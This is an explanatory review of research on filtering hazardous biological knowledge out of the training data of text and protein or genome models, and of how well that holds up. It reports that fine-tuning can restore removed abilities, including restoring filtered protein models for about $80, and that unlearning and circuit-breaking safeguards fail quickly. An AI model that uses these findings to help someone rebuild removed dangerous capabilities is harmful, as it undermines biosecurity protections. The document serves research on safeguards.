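O'Brien and colleagues trained their models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a final stage with more scientific and instructional text. Their strong filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A weaker version used the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage, so it removed only 4.96% there.

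The filtered models scored near chance on the test that hides the other options. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the corrected multiple-choice test, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject. Some of the filtered models' remaining accuracy on that test may again have come from skill at guessing.

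The team saw no overall loss of other abilities. It tested common sense, reading comprehension and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and scored high-school and college biology separately. It left virology and medical genetics out of the harmless biology score because they overlap too much with WMDP. That is a reasonable choice for a safety study, but the test then measured only textbook biology, so it can't show whether a filtered model would still be useful to a virologist.

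### Ignorance or suppression?

Fine-tuning helps show whether a model with a low score never stored the knowledge or stored it but fails to recall it. A model that already encodes a subject usually recovers it after a little more training, while one that never stored it has to learn it from scratch.

Safeguards added after pretraining generally fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which could not have taught them the missing biology. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of proxy biology papers, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. These results are good evidence that the filtered models had never stored most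 of the knowledge.

These results are less reassuring about a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is not very much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little additional cost. If the documents removed by the strong filter were of average length, they held about 47 billion tokens, so the fine-tuning supplied less than 1% as much text, though in a far more concentrated form. The researchers expect a shortage of good material to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Assembling dangerous text would take expertise that collecting harmless proxies does not, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need.

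### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. Two other teams trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful content, then gave them safety training. Certain prompts sometimes drew harmful output from these models more easily than from models trained on the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested one team's models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

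One hypothesis is that the effect of filtering depends on what the filter is trying to prevent. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small number of documents, so a model that has never read them can't easily reproduce it. Rudeness and willingness to go along with a harmful request don't require precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and examples of bad behaviour may help it learn what to avoid. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but no experiment has varied the type of target while holding everything else constant.

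The hypothesis also doesn't cover skills such as troubleshooting an experiment, which are neither single facts nor tendencies. If models learn these from harmless documents, filtering out hazardous text should leave the skills largely intact, but none of the four studies tested this.

### Removing medicine from the corpus

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models, they removed all documents that a classifier had labelled as medical. For others, they filtered individual tokens, either replacing the medical ones with a placeholder or leaving them visible without training the model to predict them.

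They express the results as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times more training compute a filtered model would need to match an unfiltered one on the removed subject. To calculate it, they find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on medical articles, then divide the filtered model's compute by that amount. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for hiding tokens.

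These numbers can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. On that basis, filtering documents left the model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million, and hiding tokens left it about as good as one with 20 million. But the smallest model they trained has 61 million parameters, and the largest needed only about 870 times as much compute. The figure of 7,000 therefore probably comes from extending the curve beyond those models, and is safer to read as "very large" than as a measurement.

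Document filtering and token filtering both had a greater effect in larger models. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering did less unintended harm to the prediction of biology articles than document filtering did, for the same loss of medical ability.

Loss on medical text may exaggerate the effect of token filtering, because this method directly stops a model from practising the prediction of medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models with questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. Their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight fall in biology with token filtering. The models also wrote answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. Answers from the token-filtered model were correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model's, and one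 described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering did much less harm to the written answers, even though it had brought the exam scores near chance, so a model can do that badly on a multiple-choice test and still have some usable knowledge.

Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers it took to restore the lost ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the unlearned model. Document filtering therefore gave little more protection than unlearning in this experiment, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had a large advantage. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures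 of recovery. Larger models, whether filtered or unlearned, needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

A model can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions after medical tokens are filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered models refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that refusing an entire subject is easy after token filtering because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, since toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words.

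They also warn that the trend with size could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few that someone provides later.

### Removable modules and larger models

Filtering the training data gives every user the same reduced model, so a developer who wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run. They also trained filtered models for comparison.

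Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. During training, the main network and the virology module process each batch of virology text together. The module learns from every such batch, but the main network learns from only some of them (about half in the experiment on real scientific text). Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete after training or switch on for approved users. With four modules, one training run gives the developer 16 possible combinations of active modules.

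Roland and colleagues compare models using a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's final loss on a subject. If the unfiltered model reached that loss 60% of the way through training, the filtered model has a compute ratio of 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the filter had no effect. A larger effect lowers the compute ratio but raises the compute slowdown. The two measures can't simply be converted into each other, because Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues followed a single model through its training.

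In a model with 800 million parameters, the team either removed text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code) from the training data or isolated what the model learned from it in modules that could be deleted. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and both methods resisted a small amount of fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. The specialist text amounted to only 1% of the general text, so the filtered models lost very little training material.

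In another experiment, the team left half of the training data unlabelled, so the filter missed the sensitive documents in that half. The filtered model's compute ratio on the subjects the filter was meant to remove was 0.85, close to the result with no filtering. Deleting GRAM's modules gave 0.60, probably because the modules had already begun to specialise and absorbed much of the unlabelled text too. If this carries over to hazardous facts, a filter that misses half of the relevant documents gives much less than half the protection of a complete one.

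Roland and colleagues then repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily on the removed subjects, while their performance on general text stayed similar. They argue that a small model gets better at predicting virology papers mostly by learning English, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned English, so more of its further improvement comes from learning virology, which the filtered model can't do without the papers.

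This is the broadest public evidence on how filtering scales, but the team trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. Larger models also seemed harder to fine-tune back to full ability, though the team used the same half a million tokens at every size, which is less data relative to the size of a larger model. The team measured only loss, so the results don't show what the models could do for a user. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which presents the same research, says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

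### Anthropic's less favourable experience

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, gave a more discouraging account on social media in 2026. He wrote that filtering out only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thought better results would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic also tried filtering out data that teaches this kind of research, but this did not give enough assurance. The company chose to rely on classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

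Wei gave no figures, and O'Brien replied that readers would need to know how much dangerous abilities fell compared with related, legitimate ones, and whether the filter was a simple word list or something more careful. He asked whether Anthropic replaced the removed documents with harmless biology or tried to repair the damage with further training, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or required the model to carry out realistic tasks. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments in full or had extrapolated from simpler ones. He welcomed the account but thought it had too little detail to change anyone's mind about filtering in either direction.

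Another participant in the discussion wrote that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and still could not show that the model was below the company's threshold for stricter protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model confirms the second claim, reporting that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain CBRN weapons. It mentions only "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for the training data, including "deduplication and classification", and does not specify what the classifiers looked for.

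Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's measures against misuse of Opus 4. They include real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and special access for vetted users. The list doesn't mention filtering the training data. Because it covers protections for a model in use, the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic didn't filter the data, but the company evidently did not base its safety case on filtering. Anthropic describes the training data for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in general terms.

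The test results don't show whether filtering affected what Opus 4 can do. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for two earlier Claude models, although it did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several other biology tests. Filtering could produce that pattern, but so could chance, since Anthropic considers the human grading of these questions unreliable. Nobody outside the company knows whether an unfiltered version of Opus 4 exists for comparison.

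### Scale, breadth or the kind of test?

In published results, the gap in capability between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size widens as models grow, at least up to 5 billion parameters. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for the disagreement, that filtering works in small research models and fails in large commercial ones. But a developer worried about weapons needs to know how much the filtered model can do in absolute terms, which the gap doesn't show.

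By the measures that researchers use, a filter could work better in a large model than in a small one and still leave the large model much more capable on the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models with about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If a model were trained with 10²⁶ operations and filtering slowed its learning of the removed subject by a factor of 30, it would still be as capable on that subject as an unfiltered model trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, almost 150 times the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used for each model. With a slowdown of 7,000, it would be slightly less capable on that subject than their unfiltered model. Nobody has published a slowdown for models of this size.

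How broadly a filter removes text explains more. Chen and colleagues targeted weapons-related text, and accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. This result fits Wei's remark about narrow filters quite well, although the study is often read as a success for filtering. Effects were larger in studies that removed much more text. O'Brien and colleagues discarded one document in twelve, most of them probably harmless, and Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a whole. The comparison is imperfect because the unfiltered models also started with different amounts of knowledge.

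Wei and the researchers may also mean different things by harm to science. The published studies tested models on school and university questions or on general text, and found little damage. Wei was thinking of scientists who use frontier models for their work. A filter could easily leave a model good at college biology but useless for vaccine research, and no published study has tested for this.

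The tests of dangerous ability differ at least as much. Most of the research models had to answer short questions from memory, the task where filtering should lower scores most. Anthropic gave Opus 4 search and research tools even for its knowledge questions, and mainly studies long, multi-step tasks. Filtering harms a model's performance much less when the model can look up what was removed, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they put the relevant abstract in the prompt. A filter could lower WMDP scores to chance and barely change the results of tests like Anthropic's.

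Differences in the breadth of the filters and the kind of test are enough to explain the disagreement, so both sides could be right about their own results. The effect of scale is still unknown. O'Brien said in the exchange that EleutherAI wanted to study it but lacked the compute, and Roland and colleagues have since covered part of the range. To settle the question, a frontier developer would have to publish results from matched pairs of large models, with narrow and broad filters. The models would need to be tested with and without search tools, on both hazardous tasks and the legitimate work of specialists.

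The choice also depends on who runs the model. Anthropic can put classifiers between Claude and its users, so filtering is useful there only if it adds to that defence. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on classifiers, because users run the model on their own machines, where they can also remove its safety training. O'Brien suggested that companies with closed models could also give most users a filtered version and train a second version on the removed text for registered biologists. Such a company would lose less by filtering broadly, because scientists who need the removed knowledge could still get it.

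## Does filtering work for models trained on biological sequences?

Some language models are trained on proteins or DNA instead of prose. Their developers can specify much more precisely which data to leave out, and the models are small enough for researchers to train many matched pairs. A UK study from October 2026 found that filtering made protein models worse at predicting viral proteins and did almost no damage elsewhere, but reversing its effect cost less than $80 in computing.

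### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. ESM-2, a widely used design, learns to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. A genome language model trains on DNA, which is written with four letters. One such model, Evo 2, predicts the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a text model predicts the next word.

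Both kinds of model learn which sequences evolution has tended to keep. Researchers can use this to estimate the effect of a mutation:

score = log P(mutated letter) − log P(original letter)

A very negative score means the model gives the mutation a low probability, often because the change would damage the protein. Researchers check the scores by ranking many mutations and comparing the order with laboratory measurements, such as growth or binding. A rank correlation of 0 would mean the two orders are unrelated. Good predictions for viral proteins could help someone design a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

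### Leaving out organisms instead of topics

Public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can exclude a group of viruses by looking up their labels. Filtering prose requires deciding whether, for example, a news story about an outbreak is hazardous.

The developers of two well-known open models left out viral data in this way. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). They did this to keep the model from spreading the ability to design dangerous human viruses, according to a passage quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). EvolutionaryScale excluded data related to viruses from the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins,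 according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

Few other developers filter their training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, catalogued 1,196 AI models in biology, most of them released since September 2024. Apart from frontier language models, only 1.4% had any documented safeguard, and about a third of those, or roughly six models, used filtered training data.

Exclusion by organism still involves some judgement. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, sorted viruses using a standard taxonomy, a database of the hosts they infect and government control lists. They had to add nine listed entries by hand because their names did not match the taxonomy, and three more viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. Viral proteins can also resemble proteins from other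 organisms. The team's training data contained 434,907 sequences labelled as viral and another 1.9 million similar to them.

### Five sizes of model and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues include researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which announced the results on 26 October 2026. The team trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. The four filters were nested, so each one removed everything that the narrower ones did.

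| Data removed | Sequences | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The team trained unfiltered models and models with the two broadest filters at every size, but stopped at 650 million parameters for the two narrower filters.

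All the models were tested in three ways. The first test measured how well they predicted hidden amino acids in proteins outside their training data. The second compared their mutation scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. The third measured how well they predicted which amino acids far apart in the chain touch once the protein folds. The table shows how removing all viruses from the training data changed the results for viral proteins on the first two tests.

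| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

A loss increase of 0.173 means that the filtered model's probability for the correct amino acid was about 16% lower, as a geometric mean. The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest models. On the folding test, precision for viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points for the model with 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points for the one with 3 billion.

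Filtering barely changed performance on other proteins. At every model size, loss changed by no more than 0.008 and the rank correlation by less than 0.009. The two largest models did slightly better on the folding test after filtering.

The gap on viral proteins widened because the unfiltered models improved more with size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's rank correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, or 36% as much, though that percentage is a rough estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. For non-viral mutations, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore reduced the improvement with size on viral mutations but did not eliminate it.

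Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could affect the exact numbers. They also stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The gap in loss was still growing then, so longer training would probably have made the filter look stronger.

### One family of viruses accounts for most of the effect

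A single family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter model's increase in loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The model's results on that family's six sets of mutation measurements fell by an average of 0.342, and together those six drops made up just over half of the total drop across all 31 sets. It was the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had done any harm. Two other families, with 14 sets between them, showed almost no change.

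The unfiltered models predicted this family far better than any other, so the filter had more to take away.

The average increase in loss is a poor guide to how well filtering protects against the most dangerous viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on the control lists accounted for 82% of the increase. Listed pathogens accounted for about 5%, partly because the test included fewer of them, but their average increase per protein was also about a fifth as large. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins, and filtering might remove more from a protein model that predicts them better.

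Broader filters raised the model's loss on viral proteins more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter excluded 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but the increase in loss was only 1.6 times as large. The narrower filters mostly affected predictions for the virus families they removed and had little effect on those for other viruses.

### Undoing the filter for $80

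Further training on the excluded viral sequences brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered models' average performance. The most expensive case was restoring a 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict hidden amino acids, which took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Mutation prediction recovered sooner, for about $16 to $23. Training the model from scratch would cost about $19,000 on the same assumptions, so anyone who has the filtered model can undo the filter for less than 0.5% of that.

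The cost rose with model size because larger models had more to regain, even though they improved faster with each step of further training. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but it would have to rise far above $80 to stop a well-funded group.

Further training without viral data restored some of the ability. When the team trained the most strictly filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its rank correlation on a set of viral tests rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, but only 33% of the gap on a second benchmark. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

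### Signals inside a filtered model

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Their set of tests, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations, and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes).

Before further training, Evo 2's average rank correlation for mutations in human viruses was 0.034, so its predictions were close to useless. Further training on viral sequences raised the correlation to 0.164, near the score of an unfiltered ESM-2 model. This took 28.9 hours on one high-end processor and cost about $115 at the price Maiwald and colleagues used. On the genome test, the improvement carried over easily to close relatives of the viruses in the new training data. It carried over only slightly to more distant relatives in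 one experiment and not measurably in another. This fits the evidence from protein models, which also learned little about one family of viruses from data on others.

Black and colleagues found a smaller recovery in the same model, Evo 2. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next letter, and guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity on 12 unseen viral genomes was 3.83 before further training and 3.55 afterwards. A control model trained further on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. The retrained Evo 2 did become slightly better than chance at identifying mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade immunity, a task it had previously failed. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for chance and 0.8 for a specialised tool.

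Wei and colleagues also used linear probes to look for useful information in Evo 2 without changing the model. As a model processes a sequence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a value such as a measured effect. Researchers fit the weights on some examples and test the formula on others. Because the formula is simple, a good prediction is evidence that the model's internal numbers already contain the relevant information in an accessible form.

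For mutations, the probe reached a rank correlation of 0.159, about as good as the scores from an unfiltered ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters. For virulence, tested with data on one virus in mice, the best layer gave an ordinary correlation of 0.46. This is evidence of encoding without recall, in the terms used earlier for facts, because Evo 2's own scores don't reveal the information the probe found.

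Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter. But a probe also learns from its examples, here 5,600 measured mutations and 37 measurements of virulence. To check how much this mattered, they fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's results were 53% better for mutations and 77% better for virulence, so Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26. A good part of the probe's success therefore doesn't depend on what Evo 2 learned from genomes.

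Even the remaining advantage could come from what Evo 2 learned from bacteria and animals about which kinds of change tend to disrupt a protein, some of which would apply to viral proteins. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it generates a sequence. A score close to ESM-2's doesn't mean that the filter failed, because ESM-2 has a different design and trains on proteins. In discussing Black and colleagues' experiment, Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter.

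### Why recovery differs from text

Filtering had a larger effect on larger protein models. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in text models, as did Roland and colleagues. Larger protein models also needed a larger share of their original training data to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger text models needed a smaller share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford pretrained their larger models on more text, while the protein models all trained on the same amount of data.

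The protein models recovered fully with further training, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models withstood it. The price of computing doesn't explain this difference. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run on a text model costs about $50 and treat it as roughly enough to undo the filter, which is a less favourable view of filtering than O'Brien and colleagues take.

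Access to the excluded data probably matters more. The protein models trained again on all the viral sequences that the filter had removed, while the text models got far less new text than their filter had removed. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of model the same proportion of the missing data, but nobody has published one.

Protein data is also much easier to collect than hazardous text. Most of the relevant sequences are public, and anyone can find a virus's sequences using the same labels that developers use to exclude them, whereas hazardous text has no such labels. Maiwald and colleagues' $80 figure excludes the cost of finding data. That omission is reasonable for public protein sequences but would be misleading for text.

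They suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed for dangerous tasks. They found that models learned little about one family of viruses from the others, which is encouraging for data controls. Such controls would do little about sequences already public, but they could cover new data.

### From test scores to harm

After further training, Evo 2's scores had a weak rank correlation of 0.164 with the measurements. If both follow roughly normal distributions, the model puts two randomly chosen mutations in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, call correlations of around 0.2 far too low for reliable malicious use.

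Higher scores would not be enough to show that a model poses more biological risk. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet translates a change in such scores into a change in risk. A working group convened by NTI (2026), a security non-profit, and the company Concordia AI says the same of evaluations of biological ability in general, including tests of how much AI helps people. Laboratory measurements of growth or binding are also limited evidence of how a virus would behave in a population.

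Black and colleagues note that a failed design matters less to a malicious user than to a vaccine developer, so a model with a low average score could still be worrying if it occasionally produces something new and viable. They tested only Evo 2's predictions, not the sequences it can generate. BioRiskEval also leaves the generation of viral proteins to future work.

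## Can a model use knowledge that its training data left out?

Removing a document from the training data doesn't always stop a model from using the information in it. The model may be able to work out that information from what it did learn, or someone may paste the document into the prompt. Even small models trained on filtered data can use a short passage in the prompt. How well a model can work out missing knowledge probably depends on whether that knowledge follows from things it has learned or has to be measured.

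### Finding Paris from distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints scattered through its training data. No document states any part of the answer, so the model has to infer it from many examples. This is harder than connecting two facts that are each stated in a document, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born.

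In one of their five tasks, the researchers gave Paris a code name, City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distances and directions from other cities. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a close neighbour wouldn't reveal which city it was, and added small errors to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures from pretraining. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each city.

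The team then asked the models what the cities were, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting them write out their reasoning. Ten fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions that depended on knowing the city, such as what people eat there.

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
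|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from known cities | The real city behind a code name | Right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models reflected the difference between a 70% and an 80% coin |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 code-named formulas | Each formula | Most simple formulas right, more trouble with complex ones |
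| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed formulas | Which two formulas | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, on average |

The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence from many training examples. Each flip was a separate example, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time.

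Fine-tuning also worked better than putting the examples in the prompt. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden values. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models probably inferred the answers during training, rather than working them out from remembered examples when asked.

GPT-3.5 was unreliable, especially on the more complex tasks. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks the team gave it. The ability may therefore grow with scale, but the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

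A filtered corpus would make this kind of inference much harder. Each fine-tuning dataset covered one narrow task and repeated the same code names thousands of times, whereas a web corpus would have a few hints scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. The researchers thought that models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything relevant to safety in this way, but suggested that the variety of pretraining data might help. The distances also fully determined the answer, since three are normally enough to fix a point on a globe. The harmless text left after filtering out biology may not determine the missing detail at all.

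### A new label for something the model knew

GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris before the experiment. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence that results like this depend on what the model already knows, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated the city and formula tasks, and another on risky choices, with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained a small add-on to one of its layers rather than changing the whole model, and examined what the add-on contributed to the model's internal numbers.

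Apart from differences in size and sign, the add-on contributed almost the same list of numbers whatever text the model was processing. Researchers call such a list a steering vector because adding it pushes the model's output towards a general concept. The team then trained steering vectors without the add-on, and these also let the model answer questions about the hidden information. For the cities and formulas, they applied the vector only at the code name. They suggest that the model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning finds a vector that leads to it.

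If that is right, the model learned that City 50337 is Paris but nothing new about Paris. Rebuilding a subject that a filter had removed would be much harder, because the model might have no concept for the hints to lead to. The explanation is incomplete, however. The trained vectors had little in common with the difference between Gemma's internal states for a real name and for its code name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. Fine-tuning all of Gemma's layers, the more usual approach, barely worked for the cities and formulas, so the results may not apply to GPT-3.5.

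Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can use facts from training to explain something new. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of how three invented chatbots behave, without any examples of that behavior. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

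They then put examples of one chatbot's answers in the prompt, as though GPT-4o had written them, and asked GPT-4o for its own name. It could identify Pangolin but mostly failed with the other two, and it was less likely to give Axolotl's name after seeing Axolotl's answers than before. It was better at describing the chatbots' habits than at naming the chatbots, so it often seems to have detected a habit without connecting it to the description in its training data. Three chatbots are a very small sample, and German is much easier to detect than a preference for vowels.

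### Inference during training and reasoning while answering

In the Paris experiment, the model had to answer immediately. Most current models can write out intermediate steps, which lets them recall relevant facts, try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A developer can read this written reasoning, though it may not record everything that influenced the answer. A conclusion that a model infers during training leaves no such record. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the conclusion appears in no training document and that the model can use it without stating it, so an auditor could read the entire corpus and miss it.

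Written reasoning is probably the more important way to get around a filter, because a model can use it to combine many pieces of general knowledge to solve a particular problem. In Calderon and colleagues' test, written reasoning recovered few of the facts that models had not encoded. But most of those facts were details that nobody could deduce, so the test provides little evidence about problems that can be solved by reasoning.

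### Can general science replace the missing documents?

Some critics of filtering argue that a capable enough model could rebuild hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. It would know the relevant principles and would have picked up hints from news reports, textbooks and even fiction about how they apply. If so, a developer could keep the knowledge from the model only by removing much of the chemistry and biology from its training data or by weakening its reasoning, and either would make the model far less useful.

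The best support for this argument comes from mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The problem was open, so no training document could have contained the solution. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, considers the result a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of trying every possibility. The AI also relied on ideas already in the mathematical literature, so a search of the corpus might have found those ideas but not the disproof.

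A model may therefore be able to produce a result that isn't in its training data. It is much less clear whether this carries over from mathematics to laboratory science.

### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have tried to test whether models can make discoveries in physics by training them only on old text. The training data then leaves out later discoveries, but the researchers know what the model ought to find. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

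Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. One answer described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the model's attempts failed, and according to Zhang Jiaxin, it usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

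In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave a series of such models a standard test of programming in Python, a language that appeared decades later, and included a few example programs in the prompt. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, these models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they slowly improved with more training compute. Every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

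The failures of these models are weak evidence about frontier models. Levine and colleagues estimate that matching GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the original ChatGPT, would take well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Old text also has to be scanned, and the scans are full of errors. With the same compute, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions.

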